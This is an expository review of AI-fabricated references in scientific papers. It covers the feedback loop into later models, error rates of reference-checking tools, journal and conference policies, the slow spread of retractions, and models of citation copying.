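Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a model fabricates a reference, an author publishes it, and a later model learns it from the published paper. Researchers have mostly argued that this happens rather than measured it. Audits measure how many fabricated references get into papers, and training experiments measure how planted text affects a model, but neither traces the same falsehood from a published paper into a later model. The closest thing to a documented case is the fabricated NeurIPS reference that had already appeared in a preprint, but ordinary copying could also explain it.

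Wang models the loop mathematically, treating text collections and AI models as two populations that infect each other. A filtered collection or a retrained model can become contaminated again. In three scenarios based on public estimates of how much online text is AI-generated, each contamination led to more than one other on average, so contamination kept growing. Better detection of AI text had the largest effect. Wang calls the scenarios illustrative. They cover AI-generated text in general, much of which is true.

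Researchers could test the loop using fabricated references that several papers have cited. They would ask models trained before and after those papers appeared for literature on the same subjects, with web search switched off. They would also need invented references that nobody has published, to see how often a model produces a match by chance. Tay suggests a similar test with false references from before the chatbot era. The non-existent article on scientific writing has more than enough citations, but it is now a well-known hoax, so less famous examples would make a fairer test.

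## Tests of tools that detect fabricated references and papers

An editor who finds a fabricated reference before publication keeps it out of other authors' reference lists, search indexes and training text. Looking up every reference by hand takes too long, so several groups have built software that does most of the checking. The best of these tools catch nearly all fabricated references, but they also flag real ones, and an honest author can lose a publication because of a false alarm.

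### How a reference checker works

Suppose a manuscript cites the invented trial by Hartmann, Osei and Lindqvist, "Velotrine in episodic migraine: a randomised trial". Before a checker can flag the citation, it has to find the reference list in the PDF and split it into separate entries. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a common extraction program, often lost entries when a list ran over several pages, and sometimes extracted only about 10 references out of 50.

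The checker then splits each entry into fields such as authors, title, journal and year. If it puts part of the title in the author field, the later search may fail even for a real paper. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared several ways of splitting entries for their own checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2%.

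CiteTracer then searches for the reference, first in a store of references it has already verified, then through any link in the entry, then in eight scholarly sources, and finally on the web. It stops once it has enough evidence that the reference is real. Other tools search less widely. HalluCiteChecker, for example, uses copies of three databases that cover mostly computing, mathematics and physics. A tool's databases may all lack a real book or an article in a small Portuguese-language journal, and the search then fails just as it does for an invented trial.

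If the search finds something close, the checker measures how close. Sakai and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

The checker treated a title similarity of 0.9 or more as a match. An invented trial called "Velotrine in episodic migraine: a randomised trial" would therefore pass if there were a real paper called "Velotrine in chronic migraine: a randomised trial". Turning "episodic" into "chronic" takes five single-character changes, and the longer title has 50 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. But if the episodic trial were real and an author cited it without its subtitle, the similarity would be only 0.6 and the checker would flag it. A real German article cited under an English translation of its title would score even lower.

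The checker then needs a rule for the other fields. If it compares only titles, it accepts a real title with invented authors, but if it requires an exact match in every field, it flags "Kate" for "Katherine", or the year of a preprint that later came out in a journal. CiteTracer therefore has a third verdict for doubtful cases, which go to a person. It uses separate judging steps for references that look real, doubtful or fabricated. When Li, Lin and Ma replaced these with one general step, CiteTracer's score on doubtful references, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

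The person who takes over should look for the work itself, not just a Google Scholar entry for it.

### Error rates of current tools

Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
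| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious tool flagged 28% of the real references. The test was small, though, and one document contained 26 of the 33 problems. Some of the problems were wrong DOIs or journal names in references to real works. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the page layout of one family of conferences, which may explain some of its 53 false alarms.

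Li, Lin and Ma ran a larger test with references from computing. They kept some references correct, changing at most the formatting, and put an error into one field of others. When the tools read the references from a PDF, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 4.9% of the correct references as fabricated and accepted 9.2% of those with errors. GPTZero's commercial checker flagged 37% of the correct references and accepted 33% of those with errors. CiteTracer accepted only two of 1,132 references with errors, but it flagged 6.8% of the correct ones. That rate fell to 3.3% with a clean bibliography file, so about half of its false alarms seem to come from misreading the PDF.

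The test favours CiteTracer because its developers sorted the errors into the same categories that the tool uses. They also tried it on 957 references that the organisers of two conferences had already identified as fabricated. CiteTracer labelled 929 of them fabricated and 28 doubtful, which is an excellent result, but the set contained no real references, so this test could not measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which searches a single database, also labelled known fabrications, 66 as likely fabricated and 28 as partly wrong.

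How often detection tools flag real references as fabricated depends heavily on how tidy the references are. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on two collections. In the first, the real references came from official bibliographic records, and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586. In the second, they came from manuscripts and other scholarly sources, and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889 (48%). GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in the first collection and 47% in the second.

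Shi and colleagues argue that the first collection is a realistic substitute for the second, because GPTZero caught 72% of the fabricated references in both. That supports their method of fabricating references, but the false alarms suggest that their real references were too clean. A tool tested on tidy records may therefore work less well on the manuscripts a journal receives. Shi and colleagues' own system did better on the second collection, catching 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagging 5.2% of the real ones. They also found that chatbots did not reliably search the web even when told to, which may explain some of the chatbots' errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

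### Why most flags can be wrong

Fabricated references are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Assume that 27 of every 10,000 references are fabricated, which is the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Assume also that a tool catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones:

correct flags = 27 × 0.95 ≈ 26

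false alarms = 9,973 × 0.01 ≈ 100

With a 1% false-alarm rate, about one flag in five would be correct. With the 5.2% rate that Shi and colleagues measured for their own system, there would be more than 500 false alarms, and only one flag in 21 would be correct. On SSRN, where Zhao and colleagues put the fabricated share at 1.91%, about two in three flags from the tool with a 1% rate would be correct.

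The tool in the first example is still useful because it cuts the number of references an editor has to look up from 10,000 to 126. But acting on a flag without checking the reference is risky. If an honest paper has 50 references and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the paper has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If the chance for each reference is 5.2%, the paper's chance rises to 93%.

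GPTZero's scan of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, suggests a much lower false-alarm rate than tests by developers of rival tools. The tool flagged 90 papers, and people confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 50 of them, so it wrongly flagged 40 of the other 250. If each paper had about 40 references, this implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4% per reference, compared with 37% and 47% in the rivals' tests. Some of the gap may arise because GPTZero was looking for references that did not seem to exist, while the rivals' tests also covered errors in the details of real ones. Both GPTZero and its rivals also have an interest in the result.

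### Looking references up instead of generating them

An AI writing system can avoid most fabricated references if it copies its references from a database. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that plans and writes research papers without letting the writing model produce references from memory. One AI agent writes six to ten search queries. An ordinary program then runs them in Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count and downloads ready-made reference entries. If it finds too few, it tries OpenAlex and, as a last resort, Google Scholar.

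Nearly all the entries should exist, but ranking by citations favours famous papers over the most relevant ones. The last resort also reintroduces a small risk of including fabricated references that Google Scholar has indexed.

Tay checked 100 references from specialised research tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, and found that these tools almost never invent references. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the references. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the database and real papers that did not support the claims they were cited for.

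Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether looking up publishers' records could correct the errors that search-enabled models made in references. Their program, clibib, takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the publisher's record without using a language model. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call clibib while searching the web. The share of reference details they got right rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they got 4.8% of the previously correct details wrong.

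In the other version, the model first wrote its reference as usual. The researchers then looked up the paper and asked the model to correct its reference against the record. With Gemini 3 Flash included, the share of entirely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of correct details.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that searching and revising work better as separate steps. That is plausible, but the second version also had the advantage of looking papers up by the web address or DOI in the researchers' own records, whereas the model in the first version had to find each paper itself. The researchers had also used clibib to build much of their answer key, which probably inflates both versions' scores.

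A lookup helps least when the model has substituted another paper's details. The second version fully corrected only two of the 14 references with this error, compared with 57.9% of those with one or two wrong details.

### Checking whether a source supports the claim

An unsupported citation passes every test described so far. To catch it, a tool has to find the relevant passage in the source and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Comparing their wording isn't enough, because "velotrine was effective in adults" closely resembles "velotrine is effective in children" but does not support it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, criticise earlier detectors for relying on such similarity or on unusual patterns in citation networks. They use a language model to reason about citations,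 then train a model that needs less computing power to imitate it, so that large collections can be checked.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works through the cited source in stages. It picks the ten paragraphs closest to the citing sentence, narrows them to three and examines these a few sentences at a time. A small model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and BibAgent accepts the answer if the model's confidence is at least 90%. Otherwise, a larger model assesses the case several times and BibAgent takes the majority answer. If fewer than 60% of the votes agree, it refers the case to a person.

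To test BibAgent, the team had a language model write 6,350 citations that misrepresented 254 recent papers, each from a different field. Some reversed a finding, while others applied it to the wrong population or turned a correlation into a cause. Experts and a second model checked the citations. With the full text available, BibAgent identified and correctly explained between 80.2% and 100% of the errors, depending on the language model it used. The same models scored 54.8% to 96.8% when they read the whole paper at once.

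The scoring was lenient because BibAgent had three tries at each citation and needed to succeed only once. Every citation in the test was also false, so the scores do not show how often BibAgent would flag a correct citation. False alarms should matter less here than with fabricated references, because unsupported citations are far more common. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong, as Baethge and Jergas found in medicine, and a tool catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about two in five of its flags would be right, even though it makes many more mistakes than the tool in the earlier example.

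Many sources are behind paywalls. For these, BibAgent collects freely available papers that cite the source and uses them to infer what the source found, giving more weight to influential papers and journals. If it finds fewer than six such papers, it makes no decision. On the 3,810 errors that were easier to spot, BibAgent scored 80.3% using GPT-5, compared with 36.2% when GPT-5 searched the web for the source.

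This method assumes that most other authors cited the source correctly. That was not true of the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, which 72.2% of citing articles misused. If each citing article counted equally, with all the rest counted against the misuse, BibAgent's consensus score for it would still be 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. BibAgent accepts a citation that scores above 0.3, so it might well have approved the error. Its developers acknowledge that it can reproduce a shared misconception, so a tool of this kind is more useful for catching a new mistake than one that a whole field already believes.

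### Screening whole papers

Other tools look for signs of problems in an entire paper. The Problematic Paper Screener, built by Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature for "tortured phrases". These are odd substitutes for technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, which appear when some authors use paraphrasing software to disguise copied text. People then assess the papers it finds. A tortured phrase is a good reason to look closely at a paper, but it does not show that anyone invented the data. Current language models rarely write such phrases, so the method probably works better on older fakes than on new ones.

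Forensic tests of data can flag honest mistakes as well as fraud. The arithmetic test GRIM rejects a mean pain score of 3.47 for 20 patients. But if one patient skipped the question and the other 19 gave scores adding up to 66, that mean is correct, and the only fault is the unreported missing answer. Mo and colleagues' figures for the Carlisle method imply about 160 false alarms for every 10,000 honest trials, if all the unretracted trials it flagged were sound. Tests for copied images, by contrast, may miss fakes that are newly generated.

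Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether AI wrote a paper, not whether the paper is false. If 200 of 10,000 papers came from paper mills that used AI for all their writing, and the authors of a fifth of the rest used AI to improve their English, a detector that made no mistakes would flag 2,160 papers. Honest authors would have written 91% of them. Real detectors also flag text that people wrote without AI. Badalova and Mayr add that these detectors cannot find fabricated references, because they do not check whether a cited work exists.

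AI agents can also check the science itself. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes them as good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. They would need a low false-alarm rate to be useful to editors. The offline models that Thelwall tested reported clear errors in most of the sound articles they read, though newer agents may well be more accurate.

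### What arXiv and conferences now require

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. arXiv still allows the use of AI. FlowingData (2026) quotes the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. He states that all authors are responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it, and lists incorrect references among the possible faults.

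arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Citations of non-existent papers count, and so do instructions that a chatbot left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. After the year is over, some authors may post only work that has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and punish the person responsible.

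The ICLR conference rejects submissions that contain fabricated references or whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. Because AI-text detectors can be wrong, ICLR uses them only to choose papers for closer inspection, and takes action only when a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. The organisers rejected 647 submissions to the 2026 conference for fabricated references, according to Li, Lin and Ma.

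ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. An automated system had flagged references in the final versions, and senior organisers had confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Authors could resubmit only through the normal process. The EMNLP 2026 organisers arranged for GPTZero to screen every reference in every submission. After senior organisers had checked the flag, one unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and make all the paper's authors ineligible for the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

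GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain whether to do anything about these papers.

Researchers disagree about how strict the rules should be. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because a false entry does not prove that the author used AI. They would rather give authors a tool for checking references before they submit. ACL holds that authors must confirm that every cited work exists, wherever the reference came from. That seems reasonable, since looking up a title takes a minute or two, but a two-year exclusion for every coauthor is a heavy penalty for one careless entry. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that Topaz and colleagues recommend checking references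 automatically before peer review. Medical journals could start with this milder step.

The numbers of rejected papers show that conferences are enforcing their rules, but not that authors have become more careful. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) said that arXiv's ban may be impossible to police at scale. To measure the effect of screening at EMNLP, Sakai and colleagues could repeat their audit of the conference's 2025 papers on its 2026 papers, then compare the change with the change at a similar conference that did not screen.

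A lower rate of fabricated references would mean that references had become more reliable, but it would be weaker evidence that the papers had. Fabricated references are useful to editors partly because they expose authors who did not check their work. A paper mill can run the same checkers before submitting and replace any flagged references with real papers that nobody at the mill has read. Sigurðsson expects these tools to be useful only briefly, as AI improves and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

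## Whether corrections and retractions reach later readers

Before a correction can help a reader, somebody has to notice the fault and complain, and the journal has to investigate and publish a notice. Databases then have to record the notice, and later authors have to see it before citing the paper. If a systematic review has already pooled the paper's data, the reviewers also have to redo their calculations. Researchers have measured delays and losses at each of these steps, though often by studying papers whose authors were already under suspicion.

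### From complaint to notice

Between March 2013 and February 2020, Alison Avenell of the University of Aberdeen, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland of the University of Auckland, and their colleagues raised concerns with journals about 292 papers by one research group. The median time from complaint to a journal's first action was 22.1 months, and the wait did not get shorter over the years. By October 2020, journals had retracted 94 of the papers, corrected three, and attached an expression of concern to 18 to warn readers that their reliability was in doubt. The other 177 (61%) carried no notice. The typical retraction notice included only 9.5% of the concerns the team had raised.

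An expression of concern is meant to warn readers while the journal investigates, but it does not come much sooner than a retraction. For 463 papers by two research groups, the median time from complaint to expression of concern was 10.4 months, compared with 13.1 months to a retraction with no earlier expression of concern. Of 95 expressions of concern, 66 were still in place after a median of 18 months, and the journals had neither retracted nor cleared the papers.

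*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of complaints, which journals handled no faster. The team sent detailed concerns about 891 papers to 206 journals between November 2017 and April 2024. By the end of that period, journals had decided only 263 cases (30%). The estimated median wait, which allows for the undecided cases, was 38 months, while a UK parliamentary committee had recommended two. The 30% figure makes journals look somewhat worse than they are, because the team sent about 70% of its complaints in 2022 or later. Of the 62 papers it reported in 2020, journals had decided 46.

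The delay is avoidable. One contraception journal decided 19 of 24 cases, with a median wait of 22 months, and retracted 18 of the papers. The publisher Termedia decided none of its 11 cases. Shivantha and colleagues partly blame the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which most large publishers follow. The guidelines set no deadlines and direct journals to ask the authors' own institution to investigate, though it has an interest in finding nothing wrong.

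*Ten Years later* supports that worry. It follows up the papers of a research group with known misconduct and many retractions. The institutions had assessed 84 of the papers and judged that they needed no action, but publishers retracted 58 of them. However, publishers assessed only three papers that nobody had complained about, and none of the 32 journals with several papers by the group checked the others after a complaint about one.

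Xu and colleagues found a median of 21.3 months from publication to retraction for retracted trials, whereas the 22.1 months is counted from the complaint. Their median also leaves out suspect trials that journals never retracted, so it can't be used to estimate how long a false trial will stay in the literature.

Another widely repeated figure has been applied to the wrong set of papers. Zimmer and Bousquet write that journals corrected only 21.5% of more than 17,000 papers reported on the comment website PubPeer. The figure comes from *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023), which sorted 17,244 papers by the kind of comment they had received. Journals had published a correction, expression of concern or retraction for 3,203 of them, or 18.6%. The 21.5% applies only to the 14,290 papers with comments that reported errors, flawed methods or misconduct.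 For papers published in 2019, the share was 34%.

Some of those complaints were presumably wrong. Pesquisa FAPESP points out that journals may have investigated many accusations and dropped them without saying so. But the blogger deevybee (2026) examined 345 PubPeer comments on papers from UK universities and found that all of them followed the site's rule that comments be based on facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. A comment can follow that rule and still be wrong, but the finding makes it unlikely that groundless accusations explain most of the missing notices.

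### How news of a retraction travels

A publisher normally posts the retraction notice on its website, marks the article, and sends updated records to the registry Crossref and to indexes such as PubMed, which links the article to its notice. Retraction Watch compiles a separate list that anyone can now download. Mo and colleagues note that Crossref acquired the list in 2023. Zotero, EndNote and Papers, programs that store and format references, compare an author's library with that list, so an author can get a warning about a paper saved years before its retraction.

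In 2024 the US standards organisation NISO published a recommended practice for passing on information about retractions. It asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the article's title, to publish the retraction notice as a separate document that is free to read, and to link the two records. It also asks publishers to send this information to databases promptly, and databases to display it. The practice does not address when a journal should retract an article.

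Publishers often fail to label retracted papers on their own websites. Er-Reguyeg and colleagues looked up their 151 retracted ophthalmology papers in summer 2023, before the NISO recommendation. On the publishers' sites, more than 10% of the article records and more than 20% of the full texts had no retraction label. About half of the papers had the retraction in the title on the publisher's site, and Google Scholar and Web of Science were significantly more likely to label those. The free database Dimensions labelled 97.3% of the papers it listed, so a database can do well even when publishers leave labels out. Among full texts found through services that locate free copies of papers, only about 80% had a retraction label.

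Warnings about a paper can also get lost between a database and an author's computer. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reported downloading the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science. The publisher had clearly marked all 47, but in the bulk download the retraction appeared only in a field for the type of article, and EndNote gave no warning. In the same discussion, Avenell's team adds that indexes never picked up the editors' notes two publishers had put on article webpages. These are individual reports, but they describe faults that would affect many users.

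*Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* advises authors to check every reference before submission, using the Crossmark button on the article's page, the Retraction Watch list or a database search. Few authors seem to do this. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis of biomedical papers in which over 94% of post-retraction citations did not mention the retraction.

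### Labels and emails to citing authors

There is little evidence that clearer retraction labels reduce citations. Er-Reguyeg and colleagues compared papers that had the word "retraction" in the title with those that did not, and the median was one later citation in both groups (p = 0.217). This is weak evidence that labels fail, because half of the papers in each group had at most one later citation, which leaves little room for a label to lower the median. The 75th percentile was 3 later citations for labelled papers and 6.25 for unlabelled papers, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

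The study that Retraction Watch reported in 2026 has a better comparison, between papers with and without notices. Avenell, Grey, Bolland and Hugo Studd followed citations of 172 trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. They had reported all 172 to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23, issued expressions of concern for 38 and put some other notice on 41, while 70 had none. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly whether or not a paper had a notice.

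The notices had appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were about to decline anyway. The result may therefore show only that late notices have no effect. The study covered just 23 retracted papers, all by one author, so it could also have missed a moderate effect. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that the result applies generally.

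A much larger experiment tested direct warnings. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, describes RetractoBot, a system that finds and emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. The researchers randomly assigned 7,958 retracted papers to a group whose citing authors would get emails and 7,963 to a group whose citing authors would not. In January and February 2024, the system delivered 246,749 emails. The researchers waited three months for manuscripts already in press to appear, then counted new citations for a year.

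The emails had no detectable effect on citation rates. The mean rate differed by −0.007 between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), and the interval seems narrow enough to rule out a large effect. Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question had not known about the retractions before the email. Respondents were only about 6% of recipients, however, and people who already knew may have been less inclined to reply.

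The emails probably went to the wrong people, since an author who has already cited a paper may have no reason to cite it again, and people about to cite it for the first time got no email. A warning in a reference manager or a journal's submission system would reach those people before they publish the citation. DeVito and colleagues suggest that such warnings may already be working, which would have left fewer citations for their emails to prevent. No trial has yet tested whether the warnings work.

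### Reviews that already contain a retracted trial

Warning future authors does not correct systematic reviews that are already published. The usual estimate is that about 5% of affected reviews get corrected. Mo and colleagues attribute this figure to a trial by Avenell's team, but it comes from the 2022 study of systematic reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. In that study, 239 reviews and guidelines had used a trial as evidence before its retraction. Authors or journals later corrected or retracted nine of the 196 reviews and two of the 43 guidelines, about 5% in each case.

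Leading journals do somewhat better. Prescrire describes an analysis of 61 reviews that had included a retracted study and were published in the 25 most cited medical journals. Of these, 11 (18%) had been corrected or retracted.

Avenell's team tested whether it helps to tell reviewers that trials they used have been retracted. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used 27 retracted trials by the bone researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, and whose writers apparently didn't know of the retractions. Two researchers independently judged how each document would change without the trials. They thought the findings of 45 would probably change, 39 of them substantially, for example from a negative effect to a neutral one. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they did not recalculate the results.

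The team randomly varied whether emails went to only the contact author or to up to three authors, and whether they also went to the journal's editor. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the review with those trials highlighted. The team sent up to two reminders. They sent emails regarding 86 of the documents, leaving out one review that had since been retracted and one guideline that had since been updated.

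Writing to several authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%, but copying in the editor did not affect it. Neither approach produced more corrections. After a year, nine of the 86 documents had led to public action: three notices, five letters and one retraction. Only four of those nine were among the 39 that the team had judged to be substantially affected. In five of the nine cases, the original article did not link to the notice or letter, so its readers would still have missed it.

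Everyone in the trial received an email, so the trial cannot show how many reviewers would have acted without one. The emails may have helped a little, since nobody who replied had already been planning a correction. Most reviewers still did nothing, and the replies show why. Some authors considered their reviews too old to matter, though four of the five reviews were still being cited in 2021. Others lacked the resources for a new analysis or said the effect was minimal. One guideline had over 1,500 citations, and its contact author asked only to be taken off the mailing list.

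Four authors asked what they should do, and there was no detailed guidance to send them. COPE says only that articles relying on retracted work may themselves need correction or retraction. For its own reviews, Cochrane now has a *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine significant impact*, which helps authors decide what to do when a published review includes data from a retracted study. If the review only mentions the study in its introduction or discussion, the authors remove the mention at the next update. Other journals could adopt the same distinction and focus their effort on reviews whose numbers may be wrong.

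### Screening trials without waiting for a retraction

Because retractions come late or not at all, some reviewers now decide for themselves which trials to trust. The usual quality checks assess whether a trial was well designed and assume it took place as described, so they don't serve this purpose. In the reviews that Avenell's team studied, reviewers had assessed the risk of bias in 25 reports of the Sato and Iwamoto trials. They rated 14 as low risk in most categories and raised no concerns about the integrity of any.

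INSPECT-SR, which Cochrane endorsed in October 2025, contains 21 checks for signs of serious error or fabrication. Mo and colleagues note that Cochrane recommends using it before reviewers extract data. Another checklist, TRACT, which Shivantha and colleagues used, covers governance, the author group, the plausibility of the treatment's use, timescale, dropout, patients' baseline characteristics, and outcomes. An imaginary velotrine trial that enrolled 400 patients at one small clinic in two months and lost none would raise concerns about timescale and dropout.

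Such screens exclude a lot of evidence. Shivantha and colleagues report that one Cochrane group screened 374 trials in 18 reviews and found that 95 (25%) should be excluded. Excluding these trials changed 14 of the reviews, six in important ways. The latest international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of the eligible trials.

Nobody has measured how many of the excluded trials were sound, but the complaints by Shivantha and colleagues give a rough idea. Journals reached a decision on 192 of the randomised trials the team reported. They retracted 112, issued expressions of concern for 50, corrected five and closed 25 (13%) without action. The share of sound trials could be higher if journals settled the clearest cases first, or lower if they cleared some false trials. It would probably be higher among trials excluded for a single missing item, such as advance registration,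 because the team usually reported a paper only when it raised several concerns.

Wrongly excluding trials can hide a real effect. Suppose ten sound trials of velotrine each have a standard error of 0.5 and together show a benefit of 0.35 migraine days a month. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.66, which is just enough to show that the drug works. If a screen removes four of the trials and the average stays the same, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.75 and the evidence is no longer clear. One false trial could do more damage, as the droperidol and fluoxetine cases show. A reviewer can limit both risks by reporting the result with and without the doubtful trials.

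The exclusions may also be unfair. Older trials are less likely to have been registered in advance. Mo and colleagues also warn that signals based on an author's history or institution can damage innocent people's reputations. They recommend using software only to choose which trials a person examines.

Guideline panels can act in the same way. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine excluded a trial from its thyroid guideline even though the journal had only corrected it. Excluding it reversed the society's earlier advice to prescribe levothyroxine to infertile women with a mildly underactive thyroid.

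### Papers that cite works that do not exist

Screening a trial's data won't reveal a fabricated reference, and journals have so far done little about those already published. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit for *The Lancet*, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, Topaz told 林. They had acted on about 45. Most of the papers had probably been out for little more than a year, and many journals may not have known about the problem. But if journals need nearly two years to act on a detailed complaint, they are unlikely to correct or retract the rest soon.

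Journals can act quickly when a case is clear. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes the retraction notice for a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the commentary on 29 September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026, after the editors noticed references they could not verify. The commentary's authors explained that they had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to format as references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate the article's figure, which broke the journal's rules.

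These fabricated references were avoidable. The authors had the identifiers, so they presumably had real papers in mind, and an ordinary reference manager could have looked up the details without a language model.

On 15 December 2025, a journal retracted a two-month-old paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong. Its corresponding author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, had requested the retraction after AI-fabricated references came to light. The professor stepped down as associate dean, and the university began disciplinary proceedings against the first author, a doctoral student. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article by a secondary-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. The Transmitter's *Retraction Watch* page lists a retracted article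 on autism services in which nearly two thirds of the references appear not to exist.

At least two of these cases involved either another breach or a mostly false reference list, so they don't settle what a journal should do about a single fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in *The Lancet* that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. He regards making up references as misconduct and holds authors responsible, whatever tool they used. Topaz and colleagues propose a narrower rule, that journals promptly correct or retract a paper if fabricated references affect its conclusions.

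The disagreement is partly about what a retraction is for. If it is meant to punish careless or dishonest authors, Bauchner's rule makes sense, and it would give authors a strong reason to check their references. A reader who finds one invented source also has grounds to doubt the rest of the work. But if a retraction is meant to warn readers not to rely on the findings, one false reference for a background statement doesn't justify it. Retracting a sound trial for that reason would remove real patients' data from every later meta-analysis and do the same harm as wrongly screening it out.

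Topaz's rule therefore seems better for papers with their own data, as long as someone checks that the data are real. Bauchner's is more persuasive for reviews and commentaries, which are useful only if they describe other people's work accurately. People would need to check each case under either rule, because the *Lancet* audit's software was sometimes wrong and most of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references.

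Topaz told 林 that cleaning up published papers is the hardest of the team's proposals to carry out, because it is expensive, no institution wants to take charge and researchers gain nothing from re-examining old papers. The team also wants research-integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, which would help readers find the affected papers. The databases would also have to list the nonexistent works themselves so that a reference manager could recognise them and warn an author who copies the reference from somewhere else.

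## Mathematical models of spread, and an estimate for AI-made falsehoods

Models of how older errors spread can give a rough idea of how far fabricated references and papers might go. The calculations below apply these models to AI-made falsehoods, but they are illustrations because nobody has measured some of the inputs.

### Using misprints to count copied references

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, use shared mistakes to estimate how often authors copy references. If an author types a wrong page number, people who copy that reference repeat the mistake, while people who take the details from the original paper do not. Misprints are uncommon, so Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at twelve famous physics papers with enough citations to contain many of them. One, a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had 4,301 citations in late 2002. Of these, 196 had the wrong volume,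 page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times.

Let T be the number of misprinted citations (196) and D the number of distinct misprints (45). Each distinct misprint has one author who made it first, so the other 151 authors repeated somebody else's:

copies per misprint = (T − D) / D = 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4

This average includes copies of copies. An author who copies a reference can't tell whether the page number is right, so authors should copy correct references as often as misprinted ones. If every reference taken from the original paper leads to 3.4 copies, then one reference in 4.4 came from the original:

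share from the original = 1 / (1 + 3.4) = D / T ≈ 23%

The remaining 77% of the citing authors copied. People who copy can also add their own misprints, but correcting for this only lowers the 23% to 22%.

The corrected share of authors who used the original ranges from 11% to 58% across the twelve papers. Most of the papers had only 10 to 30 distinct misprints, so much of this variation could be chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated the copying a million times for each of several possible shares and found that a single share of about 20% would fit all twelve papers. Their median estimate is 18%, and they give a 95% probability that the true share is below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70% to 90% of citations. Their paper *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports a slightly lower rate of copying with the simplest formula, which gives an average of 27% of authors using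 the original.

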